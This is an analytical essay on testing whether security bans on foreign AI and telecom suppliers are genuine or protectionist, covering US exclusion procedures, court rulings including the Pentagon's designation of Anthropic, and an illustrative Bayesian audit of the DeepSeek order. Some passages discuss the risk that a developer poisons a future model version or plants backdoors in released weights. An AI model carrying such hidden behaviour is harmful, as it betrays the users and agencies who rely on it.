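Applying the same test to every model suits dangers that any capable model can create, such as help with cyberattacks, because a restriction by jurisdiction would leave an equally dangerous American model on sale. Restricting by jurisdiction suits dangers that depend on who controls the service, such as espionage, since a common test would leave officials' prompts on servers in China. A government could adopt both and limit the jurisdiction rule to hosted services that handle sensitive data.

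## How courts examine a security reason when the evidence is secret

Outsiders can check how well a ban fits its published reason, but the official who signed it may also hold classified evidence. Suppose American intelligence intercepts a message in which a Chinese agency asks an AI developer for its users' prompts. The message would justify a ban on the hosted service, but publishing it would alert the Chinese agency to the interception. An official with no evidence can give the same excuse for silence, and only the people suspected of inventing the reason know what is in the file. Trade treaties let governments withhold security information from WTO panels, but domestic judges can often read it in private. Several have ruled on American measures against Chinese and Russian companies.

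### The American exclusion procedure

The order that keeps DeepSeek off civilian agencies' systems followed a procedure based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Regulations* (2021) set out most of its steps.

1. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from intelligence, defence, trade and purchasing agencies, opens an evaluation. A member can refer a supplier, an agency head can ask for a review, or the council can act on information from anyone it considers credible, including a private company.
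2. The council considers the supplier's access to data, its ties to a foreign government, the laws it must obey and whether anyone can reduce the risk. Foreign ownership alone cannot justify an order.
3. If the council recommends exclusion, it must summarise the risk assessment, including significant contrary information. It must also discuss which less intrusive measures it considered and why they were not reasonably available.
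4. The council notifies the supplier and discloses the information behind the recommendation as far as national security allows. The supplier has 30 days to reply. The council may also describe changes that would lead it to withdraw the recommendation, but it has "sole and unreviewable discretion" over whether to offer this cure condition.
5. Three officials, the heads of Homeland Security, Defense and national intelligence, each decide whether to issue an order for the systems under their authority. Whoever issues one must notify the supplier and Congress, but need not publish it.
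6. The supplier can ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. It has 60 days from the notice to do so, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains. The judges can overturn an order that is arbitrary, unlawful or without substantial support in the record. The government may show them classified evidence that the supplier's lawyers never see.

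A competitor could start this process by reporting a rival. When the Federal Acquisition Security Council (2021) drafted its rules, commenters warned that companies might submit false information to sabotage competitors. The council declined to make informants certify their good faith, because it could check their claims with investigative and intelligence agencies. It also refused to guarantee them anonymity, partly because the risk of exposure discourages false reports and partly because a supplier may need to know who made an accusation to answer it.

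The court's record contains only the recommendation, the supplier's reply, the order and whatever else the deciding official relied on, not the council's other papers. If a rival's complaint prompted the evaluation but the Secretary never relied on it, the judges might not learn of it. They can therefore test whether the evidence supports an order much better than they can find out who wanted the order.

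### The right to answer unclassified evidence

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the leading case on what evidence a company may see. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought wind farm projects near a navy training range in Oregon in 2012. The government committee that reviews foreign investment (CFIUS) ordered it to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell. Neither showed Ralls the evidence. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken the company's property without due process, because Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the president decided.

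The ruling gave Ralls no right to classified material, and the judges did not review the president's conclusion that the wind farms were a threat. Ralls later settled and sold the projects. But seeing even part of the evidence lets a company correct mistakes about its ownership or technology that officials may have no other way to discover.

In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a different case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon should have disclosed its unclassified evidence and heard Hesai before listing it, because it had shown no particular need for speed. But the judges left the listing in force while the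 Pentagon reconsidered it. Such a win improves the procedure but doesn't establish that the accusation was false.

A foreign AI developer with no staff or property in the United States may have no constitutional right to this hearing. In that case, its main protection is the notice and chance to reply that the 2018 law requires.

### How much evidence judges have required

In *Kaspersky v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the Russian company challenged an act of Congress that removed its software from federal computers. It argued that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the law made sense as a security measure. The court relied on public evidence that antivirus software has deep access to computers and that the Russian government could exploit Kaspersky's position. It did not require Congress to prove that the company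 had helped Russian spies, or to cover every other supplier that might pose a similar risk.

In 2021 Huawei lost a different kind of case, over an FCC rule that barred operators from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment from companies the agency considered a security risk. In *Huawei v. FCC*, another federal appeals court took seriously the objection that a telecom regulator has no authority to conduct foreign policy, but it upheld the rule because network security is part of the FCC's work and the FCC had consulted agencies with intelligence expertise. The judges did not decide whether the evidence against Huawei was sound, because they considered the company's challenge to its provisional listing premature. The ruling therefore supports the FCC's power to act, but it is not further evidence that Huawei's equipment is dangerous.

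Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, won its case because the government's evidence was weak. In January 2021, in the last week of the first Trump administration, the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that some 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including people in the infant-formula business, and that 5G and AI were ordinary technologies for a consumer electronics company. He doubted that serious security interests were at stake and blocked the listing in March. In May, the Biden administration agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

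The weak record does not show that the Pentagon wanted to protect American phone makers. Xiaomi sold hardly any phones in the United States, and the listing was aimed at investors. Haste, or a wish to look tough on China before the administration left office, would better explain the weak record. The case also shows the value of making an agency write down its evidence, because the judge needed no secret information to see how little evidence the Pentagon had.

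None of these three decisions depended on classified evidence, which suggests that a government with a good case can often make most of that case in public. The decisions don't prove that classified evidence is usually unimportant, because judges avoid relying on it when they can.

### The test for a contrived reason

Judges normally accept an agency's stated reason if the record supports it, even if they suspect that the agency had others. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is an exception. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since taking office. His staff had looked for an agency that would request it, and the Justice Department had agreed only after others had refused or shown no interest.

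The Supreme Court found that the voting-rights reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back. It accepted that officials may have policy preferences when they take office and political reasons they don't state. But it found a serious mismatch between Ross's explanation and the evidence of how he had decided.

The Court did not have to establish Ross's real reason, or that it was illegal. This makes the test useful for disguised protectionism, since American officials may lawfully want to help American industry but may not invent a spying threat to justify doing so. As in the census case, an AI ban would look contrived if officials chose the target first, asked one agency after another for a threat assessment until one agreed, and then gave that assessment as their reason. But much of the evidence in the census case came from outside the agency's original file, and a supplier challenging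 an exclusion order under the narrow 2018 procedure would struggle to get similar evidence.

### The "would it have happened anyway" test

An official can also have both a genuine security reason and an improper motive. American courts often handle this with a rule from *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board had refused to rehire a teacher, Fred Doyle, citing his call to a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and obscene gestures he had made at pupils. Only the call was protected speech.

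The Supreme Court split the burden of proof. Doyle had to show that his call was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board then had to show that it would have made the same decision without the call. This prevents an employer from punishing speech without letting an employee escape a justified dismissal by saying something controversial first.

Disguised protectionism calls for the same comparison. A government would have to show that it would have adopted the ban for security reasons alone, which is much harder than showing that it could have, because almost any foreign AI model presents some risk.

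The Supreme Court made a comparison of this kind in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market. The government wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users and from secretly manipulating what they saw. TikTok objected that the fear of manipulation was about the content of speech, which the Constitution strongly protects. The Court upheld the law, concluding that Congress would have passed it over data collection alone. A House committee's report had concentrated on data, and no legislator seemed to have disputed that risk.

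The government had also submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Court did not consider it, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was glad it had not.

The committee's report is moderately good evidence of what worried Congress. But a legislator who mainly wanted to help American social media companies could have voted for the same report, and the Court did not examine that motive. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while he sought a sale. Those delays are hard to reconcile with an urgent threat, though he had not written the law.

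*Mt. Healthy* applies only when the suspected motive is unlawful, such as punishing speech, and a wish to protect domestic industry usually isn't. A foreign AI developer might therefore prove that the government had a protectionist motive and still lose in court. An inspector isn't bound by that limit and can apply the same test to protectionist motives.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

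In 2026, two courts examined whether the security reason given for a measure against an American AI company was a pretext. The suspected motive was punishment rather than protectionism, but the evidence is unusually complete because the government publicly filed its whole record in the California case.

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President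 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

The formal papers followed on 3 March and relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The first law, Section 3252, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, part of the 2018 act, lets a department head exclude a supplier from the department's own purchases without going through the council.

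#### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The security case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote it after the public announcements. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary instead. The record contained no earlier supply-chain concern about Anthropic. It stated that no less intrusive measures were available but did not discuss any.

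The government's reasons also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation. After Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued that the company might poison a future version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining reason was a loss of "trust", which Michael's memo linked to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

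Officials' actions did not fit well with the fear they had stated. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The White House later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Judge Lin applied the "anyway" test and rejected that argument. The same limits had been in place for two years without causing concern, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's fear of a poisoned model would also have remained if Anthropic had signed.

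#### The appeals court's ruling

Three D.C. Circuit judges heard the other case. In April they refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the financial harm to one company with the danger of managing military AI purchases during a war, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

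The majority's argument depends on the wording of the 2018 act. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, whereas the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops doing what the user needs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use an old version indefinitely. A military that depends on Claude therefore has a real problem if the next version refuses a lawful order, even if Anthropic is honest about it.

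The majority also accepted a complete break with Anthropic as a reasonable alternative to checking every contractor's use of Claude. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless because the Pentagon later heard and rejected Anthropic's objections. On retaliation, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured AI regulation.

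Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the act beside words such as "sabotage", so it should mean deliberate subversion, which does not include a supplier openly stating its limits. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

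#### Comparing the rulings

Both courts can be right about the statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252. Their views on motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth threatened the designation over a contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the appeals court. But the ultimatum also weakens the claim that the Pentagon feared sabotage. Signing a contract would not make a company less able to poison its models, so the threat looks more like leverage to get a signature.

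The majority's definition also makes an exclusion weaker evidence about a supplier. Every AI developer shapes its models through training and could make the next version less useful to a customer. If that ability is enough to make a developer a supply-chain risk, officials could apply the label to almost any developer, American or Chinese. A court that upheld the label would be confirming that it was lawful, but not that the developer was unusually dangerous.

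On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 act stands, but the one under Section 3252 does not.

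### Other ways to check secret evidence

A judge who reads classified evidence in private hears only the government's account of it. Several others can examine the evidence or test the product independently, but they differ in what they see and who controls them.

| Who checks | What they can see | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared technical inspectors | The product, and its code or weights if they have access; intelligence files only if their mandate includes them | The agency or board that appoints them |
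| Inspector general | The agency's documents, emails and staff, including classified material | The head of the agency and Congress |
| Parliamentary intelligence committee | Classified documents and briefings, within limits set by law or ministers | Parliament and, through it, voters |
| Special advocate | The secret evidence that the government gives the court | The court, though the advocate argues for the excluded party |
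| Allied AI institutes working together | The model and each other's test results, and any intelligence their governments choose to share | Their own governments |

Technical inspectors are the best choice when officials say that a product contains a flaw or a backdoor. The British centre that examined Huawei's equipment used such inspectors. But no test of a model would show whether a foreign agency had asked the developer for data, and inspectors seldom learn why ministers want a ban.

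An inspector general, the internal watchdog of an American agency, is better placed to investigate motive. It can compare the date of a threat assessment with the date on which a company first asked for a restriction. But some department heads, including those of Defense and Homeland Security, can stop an inquiry on national security grounds if they explain this to Congress, and the president can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

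Parliamentary committees can discover failures that a single lawsuit would miss. In 2013 Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee reported that officials had known since 2003 of Huawei's likely role in BT's network but did not tell ministers until 2006, after BT had signed the contract. The committee's members come from several parties, which makes it harder for a minister to control its findings. However, the prime minister nominates them and can have sensitive passages removed from their reports. Legislators may also want to protect domestic companies in their districts.

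Special advocates come closest to restoring a two-sided argument. In Britain, the Attorney General appoints a security-cleared lawyer who reads the secret evidence and challenges it for the excluded party. After reading it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission. An advocate for an AI developer could therefore attack weak reasoning but might not know that the company had an innocent explanation for a suspicious payment.

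In 2009 the British Treasury shut Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, out of the UK financial market to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court held a secret session in 2013 to read a classified judgment from a lower court, and found that it made no difference. By a majority, the court overturned the order because the Treasury had not justified singling out this bank when other Iranian banks posed a similar risk, a flaw anyone could have seen without the secret evidence. The same objection applies to an order that names one Chinese chatbot and cites a law that binds all Chinese chatbots.

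Allied institutes can check technical claims with less risk of national bias, as British and American testers did when they jointly examined Kimi K3. An ally that sells no competing model has less reason to exaggerate a danger, but one that relies on American intelligence may hesitate to contradict Washington. Joint tests would also reveal little about why either government wanted a restriction.

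Someone who reads the secret file can usually report something useful about it without revealing intelligence sources or methods. For example, an inspector general could state that the threat assessment was finished before any company asked for the ban and covers hosted services but not model weights that run offline.

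## An audit that combines the tests, worked on two cases

An inspector who can read the file still needs a fixed list of questions and a way to weigh the answers. Otherwise, the inspector may give one memorable email from a lobbyist more weight than a dozen dull memos about servers. The ten questions below draw on trade law, economics, telecom policy, model testing and court rulings.

The inspector should apply the tests to each provision of a measure separately, because officials may have adopted one provision for security and another to help domestic producers.

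### The ten questions

The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a clear answer. A ratio of 2 means the answer is twice as probable under the explanation it favours as under the other. All the ratios are illustrative.

| Question | Documents to request | Answer expected if the reason is security | Answer expected if the reason is protection | Factor for a clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated interest: what harm do officials fear, and how would it reach the user? | Order, threat assessment, early drafts | A specific harm, the same in every draft | A general phrase, or a reason that changes | Up to 2 |
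| 2. Way of use: does the rule cover only uses in which that harm can occur? | Text of the rule, data-flow records, tests for each use | The scope follows the harm | The scope follows the rival's sales | 2 to 3 |
| 3. Home comparison: do home products with the same fault face the same rule? | Tests of home models under the same conditions | Yes | No, they stay on sale | 3 to 5 for a fault; near 1 for legal control by a foreign state |
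| 4. Alternatives: which milder measures did officials consider? | Options papers, cost estimates, written dissents | They rejected milder measures because too much risk remained | They considered none, or objected that the rival would keep selling | 2 to 3 |
| 5. Cure condition: what could the supplier change to have the restriction lifted? | Notice to the supplier, its reply, later letters | A stated repair for a repairable fault | No repair is enough, or the terms keep changing | 2 for a repairable fault; 1 for legal control |
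| 6. Who asked: did a company request the measure? | Visitor logs, emails, referrals, text supplied by companies | The threat assessment came before any request | The request came first, and officials then looked for an assessment | 3 to 5 |
| 7. Who gains? | Sales and contracts affected by each provision | Home firms gain little, or foreign suppliers gain more | Home firms gain because of where the rule draws its line | Up to 1.5 |
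| 8. Exemptions: who gets them? | Approved and refused requests | Low-risk uses | Home firms whose products pose the same risk | 2 to 4 |
| 9. Timing and bargaining | Dated findings, launch dates, negotiating papers | Action follows a finding, and officials do not trade it away | Action follows a rival's launch, with no new finding | Up to 1.5 for timing; bargaining mostly suggests leverage |
| 10. Outside review | Reports by inspectors, courts or allied laboratories | A reviewer with full access confirms the reasons and dates | The reviewer finds that officials wrote the reasons afterwards | 2 to 3 with full access; 1 without it |

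Published checklists cover parts of this list. The rules for the American exclusion council, in the Code of Federal Regulations, name thirteen kinds of information about supply-chain risk. They include the setting in which an agency uses a product, the likelihood of harm, the capacity to reduce it, and "market alternatives to the covered source". None covers whether American products have the same fault, who wanted the measure, or who would profit from it. One item concerns the reliability of other information, so the council could ask whether an informant competes with the accused supplier, although the item doesn't mention competitors.

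The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes a checklist for the opposite concern, whether a proposed rule would limit the number of suppliers, their ability or incentive to compete, or their customers' choices. Almost any ban would raise a warning on that list, whatever the reason for it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, offered a closer model in the 1990s, called "analysis of competing hypotheses". An analyst compares each piece of evidence with every explanation and looks for evidence that fits one but not another.

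The audit's grid comes from Heuer, and most of its questions come from rulings and studies of past restrictions. The selection of ten questions, the sizes of the factors and the provision-by-provision scoring are new and untested. Nobody can measure the factors yet, because there is no large set of restrictions whose true motives are known.

### The DeepSeek order in two parts

The American order of 2026 covers both DeepSeek's hosted service and other companies' products built on its models, even if those companies run the weights in the United States. Based on the public record, some of the questions have different answers for these two provisions. Factors above 1 favour the protection explanation here, and factors below 1 favour security.

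| Question | DeepSeek's hosted service | American product that runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, taken together | Prompts reach servers in China, and the rule covers that use: 0.5 | No prompt need leave the country, and the order reports no finding about the weights: 2 |
| 3. Home comparison | Chinese legal control sets the service apart from American ones: 1 | American open models might hide a backdoor too, but Beijing can give a Chinese developer secret orders: 1.3 |
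| 5. Cure condition | None, which legal control explains: 1 | The supplier can switch to another model: 1 |
| 7. Who gains | Some agencies had already blocked it, so home firms gain little: 0.8 | Suppliers must drop the model or maintain two versions: 1.5 |
| 9. Timing | Officials left the order unpublished for almost three months: 0.7 | The same: 0.7 |
| 4, 6, 8 and 10 | Not public: 1 | Not public: 1 |

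To combine the answers, the inspector starts with the odds before seeing this evidence and multiplies them by each factor. Take the provision on American products, and suppose the starting odds are 1 to 3 that protection explains it, a probability of 25%. The factor of 2 for its scope could come from a guess that officials who wanted to help home developers would write so broad a provision six times in ten, and officials concerned only with security three times in ten. The full calculation, in which every number is an illustration, is

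1/3 × 2 × 1.3 × 1 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.91

Odds of 0.91 to 1 are a probability of 0.91/(1 + 0.91), or about 48%. For the hosted service, the same starting odds give 1/3 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.093 to 1, a probability of about 9%. On these numbers, the ban on the hosted service is very probably a security measure, while the motive for the wider provision is uncertain enough to justify searching the drafts.

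The order's advice on monitoring helps with the questions left at 1. Bot Mutiny reports that, while removal was under way, the order encouraged agencies to monitor traffic, log data leaving their systems and flag unusual activity. Officials therefore considered monitoring useful for a time, and an inspector should ask why they did not offer it as a permanent alternative for copies on American servers. They might answer that monitoring would catch a leak but not a weakness that the model wrote into an agency's software.

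The other detail is that a US government website used a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, to let people search proposed federal regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Those texts are public, so a leak would have done little harm. But the DeepSeek order forbids a civilian agency to use DeepSeek's weights for the same purpose without an exception. This mismatch is more evidence that the wider provision covers too much, though poor coordination between agencies explains it at least as well as protectionism.

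### Related answers and different starting odds

Multiplying is correct only if the answers are independent given the motive. In the DeepSeek case, the answers to the first two questions are not. The order covers weights on American servers but gives hardly any reason that applies to them. Both facts come from a single drafting decision, so the table counts them together. An inspector who also multiplied by a separate factor of 1.5 for the thin reason would get 58% instead of 48%, and might report protection as the more likely explanation without any new evidence.

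Questions 6 and 7 often overlap in the same way, since the companies that gain from a rule are the ones likely to ask for it. News reports can overlap too, so several articles that repeat one unnamed official's claim should together count as one factor.

The result for American products that run the weights also depends on the starting odds and on facts that are still missing.

| Change to the calculation | Probability of protection |
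|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Start at 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 3 | 23% |
| Start at even odds | 73% |
| A developer asked for the provision before any threat assessment (factor of 5) | 82% |
| An agency lawyer wrote it to close a loophole, before any company made contact (factor of 0.25) | 19% |

Two honest inspectors could reach very different conclusions from the same file if one starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the restriction is protectionist and the other starts with even odds. Inspectors should publish their starting odds so that readers can substitute their own. An inspector can base the odds on how often comparable restrictions turned out to be protectionist, but that record is short and mostly disputed.

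The last two rows show that the first papers to request are those on who asked for the provision. That evidence could move the result to 82% or to 19%, further than anything now public. An outsider would have trouble getting it, because a company can mark the unpublished information it sends to the council as confidential, and the council then generally withholds that information even from freedom-of-information requesters. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the council may show it to a congressional committee or use it in a court case.

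### A bar on hosting Chinese open-weight models

The administration never published a text of the broader measure. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, three senior officials spent weeks in the summer of 2026 debating action against Chinese makers of open models. They were Howard Lutnick and Scott Bessent, the commerce and treasury secretaries, and Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The options included banning American cloud companies from doing business with those makers. After Silicon Valley objected, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

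Without a text for such a ban, precise factors would be based only on guesses about its wording, but the audit can still separate the kinds of rule it might contain.

**Sending requests to servers in China.** The scope of a rule against this would fit the concern about data leaks, as it does for DeepSeek's hosted service. A market-wide rule would still need more support than one for government offices, because most companies' prompts are of little interest to a spy.

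Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, the developer, before using the model commercially. Customers might never see the agreement's terms. If it let Moonshot read prompts or replace the model without notice, hosting the model in Virginia would carry some of the risks of hosting it in Beijing. A rule against such terms would address the danger and leave the host a way to comply.

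The security case is weakest for **hosting a fixed copy that the developer cannot reach**, which is how American companies do much of their business with Chinese models. Officials also changed their main complaint. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July, Bessent, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and two other officials stressed intellectual property theft. Copying does not in itself make a model dangerous to its users. The same week, British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading models at cyberattacks.

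Dependence on Chinese developers would be a better argument for a ban, but it applies only weakly to American hosts. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the developers' strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, giving something away and profiting from the products around it. But an American company that hosts the weights sells its own servers and support. Banning it from doing so would end the arrangement that gives the Chinese developer the least control, while customers abroad could still buy the model, servers and support together from Alibaba.

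According to Axios, the White House's framework for reviewing new models does not restrict open ones after release, so American open models with similar weaknesses would stay on sale. A ban on Chinese copies alone would therefore do badly on the home comparison, unless officials had evidence of planted behaviour. But not every official decision has favoured American developers. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek had no supply-chain risk label when the Pentagon moved against Anthropic.

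The evidence about who asked for restrictions is better than for the DeepSeek order, but incomplete. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Its report is stronger than an earlier claim about lobbying by the labs because it drew on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, while the earlier claim relied on a single unnamed source. But "restrictions" could mean chip controls or penalties for distillation rather than a ban on Chinese open models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not been in any conversation with the administration about such a ban, and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly denied seeking a ban on open weights. The Times is suing both OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, but the two companies were on opposite sides of this dispute, so the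 lawsuit gives little reason to suspect a slant.

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, told the Times that the quarrel was mostly about money and market power. His description fits the companies better than the officials. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had commercial reasons to oppose a ban, and they apparently prevailed. An inspector who listed only the domestic firms that would gain from a ban would miss the richer ones that would lose. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it "seems certain" the administration would blacklist some Chinese companies to protect investment in American frontier models. But by late November, according to AsiaOne, officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies. A government determined to shield its closed labs would probably have acted by then.

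Officials were instead considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure is a less restrictive alternative, but on this account officials favored it to avoid that anger, not because it would leave an acceptable amount of risk. Their concern about Beijing's reaction also suggests that they did not see an urgent threat.

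The label should at least identify which model a company uses, who runs it and where. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers. A label that said only "uses Chinese AI" would put it in the same class as a company that sends its customers' messages to China. Remler argues in Just Security that labels would be meaningless without thorough public tests.

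Together, the answers support rules on requests to Chinese servers and on hosting contracts. They make protectionism the more likely explanation for a ban on fixed copies, but only slightly, because the administration dropped the idea. A secret finding could reverse that conclusion. If testers had found a backdoor in Kimi K3's weights, officials might well have banned that model without any lobbying, though the finding would not explain a ban on Alibaba's Qwen.

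### A check against steel and Huawei

The American steel tariffs and the British decision on Huawei have much fuller records. They are an easy test for the audit, because its questions draw partly on both cases, but they still show where an inspector could go wrong.

In the steel case, most answers point to protectionism. The Commerce Department described lost sales as the harm, and the Defense Secretary preferred targeted tariffs. The government has also kept adjusting the list of goods subject to the tariffs. In June 2026, according to International Trade Insights' *Trade Newsletter June 2026* (2026), President Trump cut the tariffs on some farm, industrial and heating equipment and added steel racks and aluminium printing plates to the list. An inspector would ask whether a defence assessment supported adding the racks.

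Fotak and colleagues found no link between political ties and exemptions from the steel tariffs. If an inspector counted that finding as a factor of one-third, odds of 9 to 1 for protection would fall to 3 to 1. This could mislead, because officials can administer a protectionist tariff honestly. Fair exemptions are good evidence about the people who handle requests but weak evidence about why the tariff exists. The factor of 2 to 4 in the table should apply only when the people who wrote the rule also decided the exemptions.

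Bargaining is harder to interpret because it could accompany a protectionist motive or replace it. In March 2018 Trump used the tariffs on Canada and Mexico as leverage, writing that they would come off only if the two countries signed a new trade agreement. The government was also fairly open about wanting to help steelmakers, as the tariff law allows. The audit can show that protection was the deciding motive, but the inspector must separately judge whether anyone disguised it.

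The British case shows a larger problem with the audit. Britain had no large maker of mobile network equipment to protect, and its inspectors had examined Huawei's products for years, so an auditor would correctly conclude that the ban was not protectionist. But the auditor would also give too much weight to the security explanation, because the audit does not test for pressure from Washington.

Adding a third explanation, pressure from an ally or from Parliament, fixes this. For the order to remove 5G equipment that already contained older, tested chips, the starting weights are 60 for security, 10 for protection and 30 for pressure. The first row below gives the probability of the removal order under each explanation, and the second gives the probability that a country issuing such an order has no home manufacturer. All the numbers are again illustrative.

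| | Security | Protection | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Probability of removing tested equipment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability of having no home manufacturer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weight after both facts | 14.4 | 0.6 | 14.4 |
| Share of the total | 49% | 2% | 49% |

With only the first two columns, the inspector would report a 96% probability that security explained the removal. With the third, security and outside pressure are equally likely explanations. An inspector should add such a column whenever an ally, a trade negotiation or a quarrel with the supplier gives officials another reason to act.

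### Officials who write for the audit

Officials who know what an audit will ask can prepare for it. Suppose that at first agencies write a paper on milder alternatives for 80% of sincere restrictions and 30% of protectionist ones. Finding such a paper then multiplies the odds that a restriction is protectionist by 0.3/0.8, or about 0.4. If agencies later adopt a template, the figures might become 80% and 75%. Finding the same paper would then multiply the odds by 0.94, which would barely change the inspector's estimate.

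Inspectors can respond by giving more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as the pattern of exemptions and the drafts written before the final decision. They can also interview officials who opposed the measure. But officials who expect an inspector to read their drafts may be less candid in writing and settle disagreements by telephone, and a sincere agency would then lose written objections that might have improved its rule.

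### Sound bans with secret evidence

Outsiders can't score some orders because the reasons aren't public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, the public entry for the 2025 order against Acronis said that the order's basis was in a notice sent to the company. An auditor who counted every missing answer against an order would fail any ban that relied on secret evidence, such as an intercepted message.

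Assigning secret answers a factor of 1 avoids that mistake, but it is too lenient when the government has no evidence on file. A reader with security clearance can reduce this problem by publishing only dates and short answers. However, the public has to trust that reader, and even a short answer can reveal sensitive information. For example, confirming that the danger lies in one version of a model could tell a foreign agency which operation its opponents have discovered.

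If officials still refuse access to any cleared reader after a year, the inspector could count the refusal against them, perhaps with a factor of 1.5. That would discourage unfounded claims of secrecy. It would also make a few justified bans look worse than they are, because some sources are too sensitive to show to even one more person.

### The cost of waiting

An audit takes time, and a real threat does harm in the meantime. Suppose a foreign service would cause $400 million of damage a month if the threat is real, while an unnecessary ban would cost users $30 million a month. If the threat has a 5% chance of being real, waiting costs an expected $20 million a month and banning costs $28.5 million, so the government should wait for the audit. At 10%, waiting costs $40 million and banning costs $27 million, so the government should ban the service before the audit is finished. The expected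 costs are equal at about 7%. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the ban would stop all of the damage and that users could return to the service afterwards at no extra cost.

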